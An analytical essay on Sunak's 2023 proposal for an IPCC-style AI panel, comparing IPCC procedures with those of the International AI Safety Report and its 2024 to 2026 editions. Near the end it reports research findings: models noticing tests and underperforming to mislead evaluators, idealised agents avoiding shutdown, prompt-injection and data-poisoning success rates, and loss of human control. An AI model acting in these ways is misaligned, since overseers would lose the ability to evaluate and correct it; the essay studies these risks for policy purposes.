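# Rishi Sunak's 2023 proposal for an international expert panel on AI modelled on the IPCC

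## The speech of 26 October 2023 and the climate panel behind it

In a speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister of the United Kingdom, proposed an international panel of experts to report on the science of artificial intelligence (AI). He modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body of governments that commissions and approves assessments of climate science. These assessments review and weigh only existing research, for use by policymakers. Sunak planned to put the idea to his guests at the AI Safety Summit, which his government hosted at Bletchley Park a week later. On 2 November, governments agreed to a narrower plan for a report under a single chair, with government nominees to advise him.

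The proposal takes up two sentences of a long speech. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) cited the IPCC as an inspiration and said he would ask the summit to establish "a truly global expert panel". Its members would be "nominated by the countries and organisations attending", and it would publish a "State of AI Science report".

Sunak said that countries had no shared understanding of the risks from AI, and that without one they could not hope to tackle those risks together. He proposed to create one through a joint statement at the summit on the nature of the risks. But AI was developing very fast, he said, with each wave of systems better trained and using more computing power than the last, so the shared understanding would have to change as the risks changed. He then proposed a panel modelled on the IPCC to keep it up to date.

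The rest of the speech also put understanding before rules. Sunak said the UK would not rush to regulate, partly on principle and partly because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He announced an AI Safety Institute inside the British government to examine and test new models, building on a taskforce that had already received £100 million. He defended inviting China, saying that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. His government had also just published its own analysis of the risks, which ranged from fraud and cyber-attacks to help with biological weapons and, in an unlikely and extreme case, humans losing control of AI altogether. He admitted that some experts thought such a loss of control would never happen, which is the kind of disagreement an assessment is supposed to sort out.

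Four days later, Sunak repeated the proposal in a newspaper article, *Starkest warnings about AI have come from those building it*. He kept the global panel, the nominations and the report, but no longer mentioned the IPCC.

### How the IPCC produces a report

Sunak's panel was to consist of experts, whereas the IPCC's members are governments. There are 195 of them, according to an IPCC factsheet (2024), and their representatives take the main decisions in plenary sessions and elect a Bureau to guide the scientific work. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988, and any member country of the WMO or the UN may join. Hundreds of scientists volunteer as authors to assess the published literature. They may discuss the likely effects of different policies but may not tell governments which to adopt.

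Under the IPCC's rules (IPCC, 2018), last amended in 2013, a scoping meeting first drafts an outline of a report. Governments then decide whether to commission the report and agree its scope, schedule and budget. Governments and accredited observer organisations nominate authors, and the Bureau of the relevant working group chooses from the lists. The Bureau may also add people it knows through their publications. It has to aim for a range of scientific views, a spread of regions, a balance of men and women, and a mix of people with and without IPCC experience. There are three working groups, which cover the physical science, impacts and cutting emissions.

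Experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts both review the second, for at least eight weeks. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who make sure the authors deal with the comments, and the IPCC eventually publishes the drafts, comments and authors' replies on its website. Sunak's description of the IPCC as a body set up to reach consensus is fair but incomplete, because its rules also require authors to set out differing views that have significant scientific support.

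The IPCC is best known for the last stage. A companion factsheet from the IPCC (2024) separates "approval" from "acceptance". Approval is for the Summary for Policymakers, the short document at the front. Delegates go through it line by line until the participating countries agree on the wording, and the scientists who drafted it are present to make sure that every change stays consistent with the full report. Governments only "accept" the full report, which means they endorse it as comprehensive, objective and balanced without arguing over each sentence.

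Governments have many chances to influence the report. *Politics of approval*, a scholarly chapter on the process, traces their efforts from the election of the Bureau and the approval of the outline, through the nomination of authors and the review rounds, to the final session, where delegations sometimes receive the last draft of the summary only an hour before talks begin. Because governments negotiate and endorse every line of the summary, the report has an authority that scientists alone could not give it.

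IPCC assessment cycles have typically lasted five to seven years, according to an interview in The Wire Science, and they have been getting longer. By the dates in Carbon Brief's April 2026 *Q&A* on the dispute over the next reports, the first cycle took 21 months from its opening session to its closing synthesis report, the fourth took five years and seven months, and the sixth took almost seven and a half years. The Covid-19 pandemic and an unusual number of extra reports account for part of the sixth cycle's length. The seventh began in July 2023, three months before Sunak spoke, and its synthesis report is due in late 2029, according to the IPCC's *Seventh Assessment Report* page.

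Even that schedule is incomplete, because governments have not agreed when the three main reports should appear. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa reports that they failed to agree for the sixth time in a row, and that the IPCC's chair called the talks a "profound disappointment". Dozens of countries want all three reports in time for a UN review of climate action in 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of publishing the volumes on impacts and emissions cuts afterwards, arguing that poorer countries need more time to contribute and review. At a resumed session in December, members agreed a budget for 2027 but postponed the timetable decision again, to March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

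The IPCC was an odd model for a panel meant to keep up with AI. Universal membership, government review and line-by-line approval give its reports authority but also make them slow to produce, and Sunak did not say which of these features he wanted to copy.

### Earlier plans for an AI panel

The idea was already five years old when Sunak gave his speech. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, issued on 7 June 2018, called for an international study group that would become a global point of reference for AI research. By that December the group had been named the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, and WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* reported that its founders meant to model it on the IPCC. Under the mandate published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would produce "reports and assessments, at the request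 of its members", on subjects from data access to the future of work.

The plan did not go ahead in that form. The United States was the only member of the G7 group of rich democracies that refused to join. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) reports that the body became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) because the first Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change. Brookings links the new name to American membership, but WIRED was already using it in January 2020, when the United States was still refusing to join. The United States joined later that year because it worried that China would otherwise gain too much influence, according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership*.

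GPAI started work in 2020 with fifteen founding members, including the UK. Experts joined expecting to recommend policy, but several governments, including the US, insisted that policy was for governments and that GPAI should supply practical tools. Two centres, in Paris and Montreal, ran the substantive work, so other members felt little ownership of it. The budget was never secure, because it is difficult for one government to fund another's research centre, and staff kept leaving. In July 2024 GPAI merged with the AI policy work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* now lists 46 member countries and the European Union. When Sunak proposed an IPCC for AI, he did not mention GPAI, although it was what remained of an earlier plan for such a panel and the UK had belonged to it for three years.

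In July 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) examined four kinds of international body. One was a "Commission on Frontier AI", which would convene experts to establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of the most advanced systems. (One of the eleven authors was Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who later chaired the report agreed at Bletchley.) Ho and colleagues thought the goal worthwhile because experts disagreed sharply and some risks might call for action before they materialised, but they were much less sure that the commission would work.

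Ho and colleagues worried mainly about how little research there was to assess. The latest IPCC assessment, they noted, drew on some 14,000 scientific papers, and research on the risks of advanced AI offered nothing comparable. Governments nominate the IPCC's experts, but the settled methods of a mature discipline help those experts resist political pressure. AI had no such discipline, so wide political representation might get in the way of real consensus. Given the pace of the technology, Ho and colleagues suggested that less institutionalised advisory panels, with less political authority, might serve better. They made this suggestion three months before the speech, and it fairly describes what governments would settle for at the summit.

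Politicians were less hesitant. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the G20 summit in New Delhi that the world would need a body similar to the IPCC (The Federal, *European Commission president pitches for AI regulation framework*, 10 September 2023). On 13 September she repeated the call before the European Parliament, and The Peninsula quoted her as wanting the body to include technology companies as well as scientists and independent experts. The United Nations announced an advisory body on AI on the day of Sunak's speech.

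The proposal closest to Sunak's in timing and wording appeared in the Financial Times on 19 October. It was written by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman 2023), they argued that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of what AI was and where it was heading, and needed one before they regulated. They addressed their plan to the Bletchley summit by name. Their panel would do no primary research and make no policy proposals, and computer scientists would run it instead of diplomats or political appointees. This departed from the IPCC more than they acknowledged, because it kept the climate panel's use of scientists but left out the role of governments.

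### The Carnegie design and the gaps in the speech

The day after the speech, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, published a longer list of design principles. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) gives far more detail than Sunak's two sentences. Its seven authors again include Schmidt, along with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

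Suleyman and colleagues confined the panel to safety and security and left everything else to other forums. It would regularly evaluate what AI systems could do, how fast they were improving and when they might pass particular technical milestones. It would also help to produce measures where no agreed ones existed, which comes close to the original research that Suleyman and Schmidt had ruled out eight days earlier. Sunak's title for the report, "State of AI Science", suggests a survey of the whole field, but his argument was only about risks. He never said which scope he meant, or whether the report would appear once or every year.

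The Carnegie group's chief concern was independence. They wanted the panel to have no regulatory or policymaking powers, to produce analysis free of commercial bias, and to have stable funding so that no funder could pressure it. They did not know where the money would come from, and they put long-term funding first among the questions for further discussion. Sunak said nothing about funding. Brookings, considering GPAI's troubles, later estimated that a new international body needs at least five to seven million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years, which is a small sum for governments.

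Getting information from companies would be a bigger problem for an AI panel than it ever was for climate scientists, because much of the leading work on AI happens inside private firms. A panel that reads only published papers will miss a good part of it. Suleyman and colleagues proposed protecting firms' intellectual property so that they would feel comfortable sharing details. They proposed no way to compel a firm that declined, and the earlier article's fallback in that case was to collect whatever was public. In a different part of the speech, Sunak said that companies had given the UK privileged access to their models, and that this was why Britain was well placed to host a safety institute. He promised to make the institute's work available to the world, but did not say whether an international panel would see what the British testers saw.

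Sunak was more specific than the Carnegie paper about who would choose the panel. The paper called for experts from around the world without saying who should select them, while Sunak gave the choice to the countries and organisations at the summit. This would fill the panel quickly, but it made a "truly global" panel harder to achieve, because the British government had drawn up the guest list, whereas the IPCC is open to every member of the UN. Companies were also invited, so his wording, taken literally, would have let AI developers nominate some of the people assessing their products. He also left out the IPCC's second step, in which someone other than the nominating governments makes the selection.

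### First reactions

Some of the objections predate the speech, because Schmidt and Suleyman had already been criticised. In *AI hysteria is out of control*, published in the online magazine Spiked on 24 October, Norman Lewis blamed the experts themselves for the panic. He predicted that a panel of them would "institutionalise a technocratic and fear-ridden narrative" and move the debate out of public view into government and big technology firms. He called the IPCC a "debate-ender".

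Lewis wrongly said the proposed panel would regulate AI, when the proposal kept it out of policy altogether. His point about accountability is better. It applies most to the Schmidt and Suleyman version, in which researchers would answer mainly to one another, and less to the IPCC, where governments, many of them elected, review the summary line by line. Sunak's panel would have fallen between the two, since governments would have named its members but, as far as he said, had no role after that.

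The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, criticised the IPCC model itself. In *Ex Google CEO's Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, a response to remarks by Schmidt, its senior fellow James Broughel said that IPCC reports overstate the dangers of climate change and play down uncertainty, and that such bodies push scientists into an artificial consensus. He said an IPCC for AI would be a "historic mistake".

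Broughel's statement includes no examples, and the IPCC's rules are evidence against it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), a paper urging the largest AI research conference to take up consensus-building, describes how IPCC authors reach agreement by argument rather than by vote. Where they cannot agree, they use fixed terms tied to scales of likelihood and may set out the rival interpretations. These rules do not prove that authors follow them, but the clearest recent case of outside pressure on the IPCC is the dispute over its timetable, where the pressure comes from governments in no hurry to see the reports. Kari De Pryck of the University of Geneva told Carbon Brief that there was clearly obstruction, though she found some of the concerns about inclusion legitimate. For an AI panel built on the same lines, such delay would be a greater risk than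 excessive alarm.

Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected to Sunak's plan to understand AI before regulating it. In Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), a set of responses collected on the day of the speech, he said that the claim not to understand AI ignored a great deal of research into how it works and what harm it does. In his view, waiting for full understanding let companies decide what AI would look like and left governments to deal with the consequences. Legislators had not waited in the past. The European data protection directive of 1995 set rules for automated processing long before modern AI, and laws against discrimination apply whatever the technology.

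Gill (2023) partly answers this criticism in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Gill credited Sunak with wanting the facts before the solutions and thought that holding back on rules kept the government agile. This supports caution about rules for the newest systems, but it does not address Mittelstadt's point that many of the harms were already well understood. Governments can also set up an expert panel without delaying regulation. Von der Leyen called for hers in the same address in which she urged the European Parliament to pass the AI Act quickly, and governments concluded the UN climate convention four years after they created the IPCC, without waiting for the science to be complete. Mittelstadt's criticism therefore applies largely to Sunak's regulatory policy, not to the panel.

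Matthew Gill, who wrote the Institute for Government comment, had more practical doubts. He wrote that Sunak was near the end of his term and perhaps lacked the stature to convene world leaders. He added that the United States, the European Union and China all mattered more to the future of AI than Britain did, and that the British government was still working out its own domestic position. Gill nonetheless said the gamble would have succeeded if in three years' time, which meant October 2026, the UK found itself "at the forefront of an IPCC-style international network and secretariat" that was setting the global agenda on AI. Sunak had not asked for a network or a secretariat.

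## What the Bletchley summit agreed to

Sunak had proposed a panel of nominated experts who would publish a report. On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, the countries present agreed instead to support a report by Yoshua Bengio, whom Britain commissioned as its chair, and a group of AI academics he would choose. The nominees would advise him through an Expert Advisory Panel of representatives from the countries at the summit and "other partner countries". The UK government, as chair of the summit, set out these terms in a short statement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023).

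Britain limited the report to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It would summarise existing research and identify where more was needed, without making recommendations on policy or regulation. Britain would supply the secretariat, and Bengio had to deliver the report before the next summit, which South Korea would host in May 2024. The statement included the aim of sustaining a shared understanding as AI improved, but it commissioned only one report.

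Bengio had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. In *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, an announcement by Mila, his research institute in Montreal, he said that countries needed "the scientific lay of the land" before they could start to collaborate.

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) recalled his proposal for a global panel that would publish a report, compared it again to the IPCC, and announced that "the whole international community has agreed". Only 29 countries and the European Union had agreed, far fewer than belong to the IPCC. He was right that they had promised to nominate experts, but they had not agreed that the experts would publish anything. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is more exact. It records that the countries "welcomed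 the UK's initiative" and that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned Bengio.

Neither Sunak nor the chair's statement gave a reason for the change. The deadline was probably one reason, since about thirty nominees would have struggled to choose authors, settle a scope and agree a text in six months.

The number of countries varies across documents. Data Center Dynamics' *AI Safety Institute will work with others round the world, says Sunak* gives 28 countries and the EU as signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's joint statement on the risks. The chair's statement lists 29 countries and the EU as present. Bengio's blog post *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* refers to a resolution by 30 countries with representatives of the EU and the UN, although the chair's statement records only an agreement to support the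 report. Thirty is the correct number for the advisory panel. The extra country is New Zealand, which is not on the list of those represented at Bletchley but later nominated a member.

### The rules of 1 February 2024

Three months after the summit, the UK government published the report's rules in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), whose title was also the report's new name. The government's press release of the same day, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, said that the IPCC's practice had helped to inspire the rules. The opening principles clearly resemble the IPCC's, calling for reports that are comprehensive, objective, neutral on policy, and open about their sources and their contributors' interests. The rules on who makes decisions resemble the IPCC's much less.

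Because the field moves fast, the rules let the writers cite high-quality work that has not been peer reviewed, but do not define quality. Bommasani says the writers came to judge a source by its originality, its impact and its openness about methods, earlier work, limitations and opposing views. The IPCC also admits some unreviewed material, but its procedures require authors to justify it and give reviewers access to it. Even so, a poorly supported claim about the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers got into its 2007 report, as Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, recounted in *Aspiring to consensus* (2025), a conference talk. The IPCC publicly regretted the claim in 2010 and, after an outside review, adopted a procedure for handling errors, which the AI rules lack.

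Under the rules, the first report would appear in two versions, in the second and fourth quarters of 2024, and the secretariat would explore options for continuing afterwards. The chair has the final say on the scope, the writers, and the content, including the wording. He appoints the writing group and the senior advisers who guide it. The secretariat can suggest writers but cannot overrule him, and he does not have to pick anyone a government has put forward. Bengio said in the press release that the countries would "all have a hand in its writing", which exaggerates their role under these rules.

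Each country gets a seat on the Expert Advisory Panel. The rules list 31 nominees from the nations at the summit and one from the UN; the press release lists 30 nations, the EU and the UN, for the same total of 32. The panel must meet at least twice during each report, with Bengio as chair, to comment on drafts. The membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), updated that July, has 33 seats, including a new one for the OECD, and two were still waiting for a nominee. Many members are professors or chief scientific advisers, but there are also career officials, a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce and the chief technology officer of Sony, whom Japan nominated. Sunak's wording might have let companies nominate members themselves. They do not, but a government can still choose a company executive.

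When panel members disagree about the text, the chair and the secretariat try to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, the chair decides. The panel then sees a near-final version, and any member who still objects may have a differing view recorded in a footnote or an appendix. In the interim report of May 2024, for example, Ireland's representative "noted concern that the general tone of the report is excessively negative" (quoted in Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*).

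Pouget and colleagues wrote that the British government set these rules unilaterally. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the web page for the first full report, says that the chair and the panel agreed on them. The government published the rules on the day it announced the panel, which fits Pouget and colleagues' account better, though the nominees may have seen a draft.

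| | IPCC | Report agreed at Bletchley |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissions it | Member governments, in plenary | The British government, with the support of the countries at the summit |
| Who picks the authors | The bureau of the relevant working group, largely from lists that governments and observer organisations supply | The chair |
| Who approves the text | Governments: the summary line by line, the chapters as a whole | The chair |
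| How dissent appears | Authors describe rival scientific views; a government may have its own disagreement recorded | Writers describe disagreement among experts; a panel member may add a differing view in a footnote or appendix |
| How long a report takes | Typically five to seven years for a full cycle | Six months for the interim report, just under 15 for the first full one |
| Legal standing | An intergovernmental body that two UN organisations founded; its reports do not bind governments | A publication commissioned by one government, with no founding treaty; it does not bind governments |
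| Permanence | A standing body since 1988 | One report at first; Britain provides the secretariat until countries agree on a long-term host |

The temporary arrangement was still in place in November 2025, with the secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute (the renamed AI Safety Institute), according to a press release from the office of the chair of the International AI Safety Report. The rules were supposed to be reviewed and updated before any further report, but the update log on the page that hosts them, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), shows only a change to the list of members by July 2025. The IPCC has also been slow to revise its rules. Its principles call for a review at least every five years, but delegations were still discussing how and when to hold one, according to the IPCC's *Review of Principles* (2026).

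### One disputed sentence under both procedures

Suppose a draft says that some researchers expect humans to lose control of advanced AI within decades, and one government finds this alarmist. Under the Bletchley rules, its nominee can object at a panel meeting or in comments on the draft. The secretariat collects the comments and coordinates the edits. Bengio may well change the sentence, perhaps by adding that other researchers think such a loss implausible. If the nominee is still unhappy and the panel cannot agree, Bengio decides. If he keeps the sentence, the nominee can add a footnote after seeing the near-final text, but the government cannot delay the report.

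In the IPCC, the same government would see the sentence in the second draft and object in its written comments. The authors have to address the objection, but they can keep the sentence, because governments accept chapters as a whole and the authors remain responsible for the content. If the sentence is also in the Summary for Policymakers, it is harder to keep there, because a delegate can object to that line and the session then has to look for wording that everyone will accept. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the chapter. They are in a weaker position if the delegate wants the sentence cut, since leaving it out need not contradict anything.

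If governments still disagree, the IPCC (2013) principles allow a government to have its differing view recorded. Austria did this in 2007, when the summary on cutting emissions said that nuclear power could supply 18% of the world's electricity in 2030 at certain carbon prices. A footnote says that Austria could not agree. So a lone objector has no formal veto in the IPCC either, but it can use up hours of a session in which delegates still have many other lines to approve.

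If the IPCC's delegates approve the sentence, perhaps in a softer form, it also carries more weight afterwards because the objecting government has endorsed it, whereas a government whose nominee lost the argument with Bengio has not endorsed the wording he kept.

### Speed, independence and government approval

A chair with the final say is clearly faster, but line-by-line approval explains less of the difference than one might expect. In March 2023, governments took seven days to approve the 36-page summary that closed the IPCC's sixth cycle. *Contentious issues during IPCC's Synthesis Report approval* (Bose and Bomzan, 2023) reports that they finished more than 48 hours late, but the cycle had lasted more than seven years. The review rounds matter more for a report on a short deadline. Two rounds of eight weeks, the IPCC's normal minimum, would have taken up over half the time between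 the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Governments can also hold up the IPCC's timetable, as they have in the current cycle, while Bengio's advisers have no such power over his.

The final say also protects the text. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that weakened the 2023 summary. John Houghton, a senior figure in the IPCC, wrote in 2007 that governments had never changed the summaries for political reasons, but *Governmental Approval*, a chapter on the process, reports that social scientists increasingly dispute such claims. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), an account of an expert workshop, predicts that an AI body modelled on the IPCC would face similar pressure, because frontier developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to present the risks of their systems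 conservatively.

The British government goes too far, though, when it says on its page for the 2025 report that no government influenced the content. In the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanked the panel, many of whose members work for governments, for helping to shape the scope and for commenting on the full draft. He also wrote that Britain had agreed to give the writers "complete independence". His two statements are consistent if independence means that governments could advise but not decide.

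It is hard to know how much they achieved by advising. The IPCC's process, though political, is more open. The IPCC publishes its drafts and review comments, and a reporting service watches the approval sessions, which is how EcoWatch knew who had pushed for what. The AI rules do not require anyone to publish the drafts or the panel's comments. Readers see a dissenting footnote if an objection fails and a member asks for one, but they may not learn of objections that succeeded and changed the text.

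Because the chair is independent, governments can reject the report's findings. The interim report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any government that supported it, and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update published that November, states that the panel gave "technical feedback only". Approved IPCC summaries carry more weight because, as *Governmental Approval* explains, governments are generally expected not to question a statement in the UN climate negotiations once they have approved it. In negotiations over AI, governments could still question statements from Bengio's report.

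Approval does not fully bind governments, however. When the IPCC finished its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States put on record that approving the summary did not mean endorsing all its findings, and Saudi Arabia recorded its "substantial disagreement" with references to national climate pledges. A report can also be influential without approval. Pouget and colleagues give the example of the 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change, which the British government commissioned alone and the UN then used in its own work.

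Pouget and colleagues also describe a UN committee on radiation whose scientists write reports that governments review but do not approve, which is close to the Bletchley model. They doubt that it would suit AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic benefits and safety standards, while AI involves both economic and security interests. They propose two reports, a slow one that governments help to write and a yearly one on advanced AI led by independent scientists. This seems right. Britain's choice was sensible for a first report due in six months, and the lack of government approval will matter mainly if countries try to negotiate an agreement based on the findings.

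### Assessing a science that is not settled

Ho and colleagues had worried that AI lacked a mature science, and the rules deal with this by not requiring agreement. Reports must set out where experts agree, where and why they disagree, and the limits of the evidence. The IPCC also started with much less certainty than it has now. Skea's talk traces its conclusions from 1990, when its authors were certain of little more than that the greenhouse effect exists and that human emissions were adding to greenhouse gases. In 1995 they found that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate. They did not call human-caused warming unequivocal until the sixth cycle.

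The IPCC's history is encouraging, but it makes the task for AI look somewhat easier than it is. The IPCC's First Assessment Report, published in 1990, could at least draw on basic physics that its contributors agreed on, and its subject did not change whenever a company released a new product, as AI does. The rules for the AI report also lack the IPCC's standard terms for grading findings, so Bengio has to decide how to distinguish a fringe worry from an even split among experts.

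Bommasani, who was in the writing group for the interim report, argued in October 2025 that reporting disagreement is not enough. He considers Bengio's report the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy, but says that nobody has a proper process for turning such evidence into consensus. The report already takes more than a hundred people many months, so he would not add this task to it. He would rather try out parts of the IPCC's procedure at the NeurIPS conference, starting with a standing working group, debates, and surveys before and after the conference.

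He borrows the IPCC's method of choosing authors, its published conflict-of-interest policy, and the scientists' veto over governments' edits to the summary. He would begin with technical questions that are delaying policy. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires developers to test some models by methods that reflect the state of the art, but researchers have not agreed on what those methods are. They also disagree about whether the amount of computing power used to train a model is a good way to decide which models a law should cover.

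Bommasani disputes the complaint that AI researchers disagree too much for any of this to work. He says that climate scientists once disagreed vehemently too, and that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on how to measure it. For example, Bengio's report found broad agreement that the risk of making AI more openly available should be judged by how much it adds to existing risks. Experts still disagree about how much it adds.

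This is a good argument for seeking consensus on measurement, but a much weaker one for seeking it on the disputed sentence about loss of control. Bommasani concedes that the search for consensus draws the IPCC towards quantified expected outcomes and can lead it to play down extreme possibilities, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. An IPCC-style session might well agree on such a sentence by making it vague. Bengio can print it with the opposing view beside it, though readers then depend on him to describe both sides fairly.

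## The reports of 2024 to 2026

By February 2026, readers could judge Bengio's fairness from five publications: an interim report, two full editions, and two shorter updates published between the editions.

| Publication | Date | Contributors | Scope | Summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 experts | General-purpose AI and a wide range of its risks | Seoul, May 2024 |
| First full edition | 29 January 2025 | 96 experts | The same, at nearly 300 pages | Paris, February 2025 |
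| First update | October 2025 | 18 writers | New capabilities and what they mean for selected risks | None |
| Second update | November 2025 | 13 writers | Safeguards and risk management | None |
| Second edition | 3 February 2026 | Over 100 experts | "Emerging risks" at the frontier of AI | India, February 2026 |

The expert counts include the advisory panel and the senior advisers. The writing teams were much smaller, with 17 people in 2024 and just over 30 in 2026.

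### The interim report and the first full edition

The interim report covered only general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It left out autonomous weapons, which other forums discuss, and systems built for a single job. It sorted the risks into three groups that the 2026 edition kept: malicious use, malfunctions, and "systemic" risks that come from wide adoption, such as job losses.

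The report contained no agreed forecast of AI progress. Some experts expected slow progress and others extremely rapid progress, and they disagreed about whether adding computing power would be enough to make AI reliable. The findings about the present were firmer. Developers understood little about how their own models worked, and no technique gave strong assurance against harm. The report also found no strong evidence that existing systems made biological weapons easier to obtain than an internet search did, and no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated hacking, but these two findings became outdated sooner than the others.

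Bengio acknowledged that six months had not allowed wider consultation. He had excluded company representatives to avoid conflicts of interest and consulted only a few civil society groups, and he invited both to send evidence for the next edition. Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish panel member who found the tone too negative, also wanted later reports to cover the effects of AI on education, democratic processes and the supply of information. He called the lack of anything on human rights assessments a significant omission.

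Bengio and colleagues published the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025) lists some of the risks the report covers: manipulation of public opinion, biological and chemical attacks, environmental damage, copyright infringement and loss of privacy. Bengio and colleagues still found it hard to estimate reliably what general-purpose AI could do.

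### Why the series added updates

The UK government published the first update to the report in October 2025. Bengio wrote in the foreword that AI was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", and that significant changes could happen within months, sometimes weeks.

The main change since January was the spread of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. Developers had trained them by rewarding correct solutions. The best models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also fixed over 60% of the real software faults in a well-known benchmark, up from about 40% in late 2024 and almost none at the start of that year. They did much worse in more realistic tests, where the best agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks in a customer service simulation and 30% in a simulated software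 firm.

The UK government published the second update, on safeguards, in November. With ten tries, attackers who hid instructions in the material given to a model still got past its defences about half the time. Attackers could also plant a hidden fault in a model by adding as few as 250 malicious documents to its training data. The number of companies with a published safety framework had more than doubled during the year, to at least 12.

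Much of this evidence, including the success rates for attacks, comes from the companies themselves. An asterisk marks every reference published by an AI company or written mostly by company staff. Readers can therefore discount such evidence, but independent evidence is still missing.

### The second edition

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the second edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped the first edition's coverage of bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. Bengio's reasons were that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest and that a narrower report would complement the new UN panel on AI.

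The International AI Safety Report 2026 also added forecasts, prepared with the Forecasting Research Institute, and four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to accelerating progress. Its stated aim was to help policymakers with the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. This is close to Sunak's case for understanding AI before regulating it, though he said much less about the risks of waiting.

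Assessments of the risk from biological weapons had changed since 2024. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice make such weapons. On hacking, the writers reported that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in their operations, but the summary overstates one result. Bengio and colleagues write that an AI agent in a competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". The UK government's October update, which evidently gives the same result, says that the vulnerabilities were synthetic. The figure is therefore a weaker guide to how well AI would find flaws that nobody planted.

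The report cites two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found AI had no effect on overall employment, and other research that found fewer jobs for young workers in the most exposed occupations. According to the report, economists' forecasts differ partly because they disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people.

Eighteen companies reviewed the draft of this edition, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. The writers decided which comments to accept. Sunak has taken advisory posts at Microsoft and Anthropic since leaving office.

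### Loss of control from edition to edition

In the interim report, Bengio described the plausibility of losing control of AI as "highly contentious". He defined loss of control as a future in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain advanced AI agents, even once it is clear that they are causing harm. Experts broadly agreed that the systems of 2024 posed no significant risk of this kind, but they disagreed about future systems. Some thought such scenarios implausible, some thought them likely, and others thought them unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. There was no agreed method for deciding between these views, and Bengio warned that expert opinion could not replace research.

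Much of the evidence about loss of control at that point was mathematical. In models of idealised agents, many agents resist interference, gather resources and avoid being switched off because these steps help them reach their goals. The report noted a weakness in this work, which is that most of the proofs assume a goal chosen at random, whereas developers have considerable influence over the goals their systems acquire. It also noted that an irreversible loss of control need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet.

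The UK government's October 2025 update describes experiments in which models recognised when researchers were testing them and changed their behaviour. A few models misled their evaluators, for example by underperforming. The update cautiously calls this research "preliminary", notes that it comes mainly from laboratories, and says that such behaviour "potentially" raises the risk of losing control. It does not report how experts are divided on the question.

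In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues defined loss of control more strictly, as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They discussed only "active" loss of control, in which AI itself undermines human oversight, and not the "passive" kind, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer exercise control.

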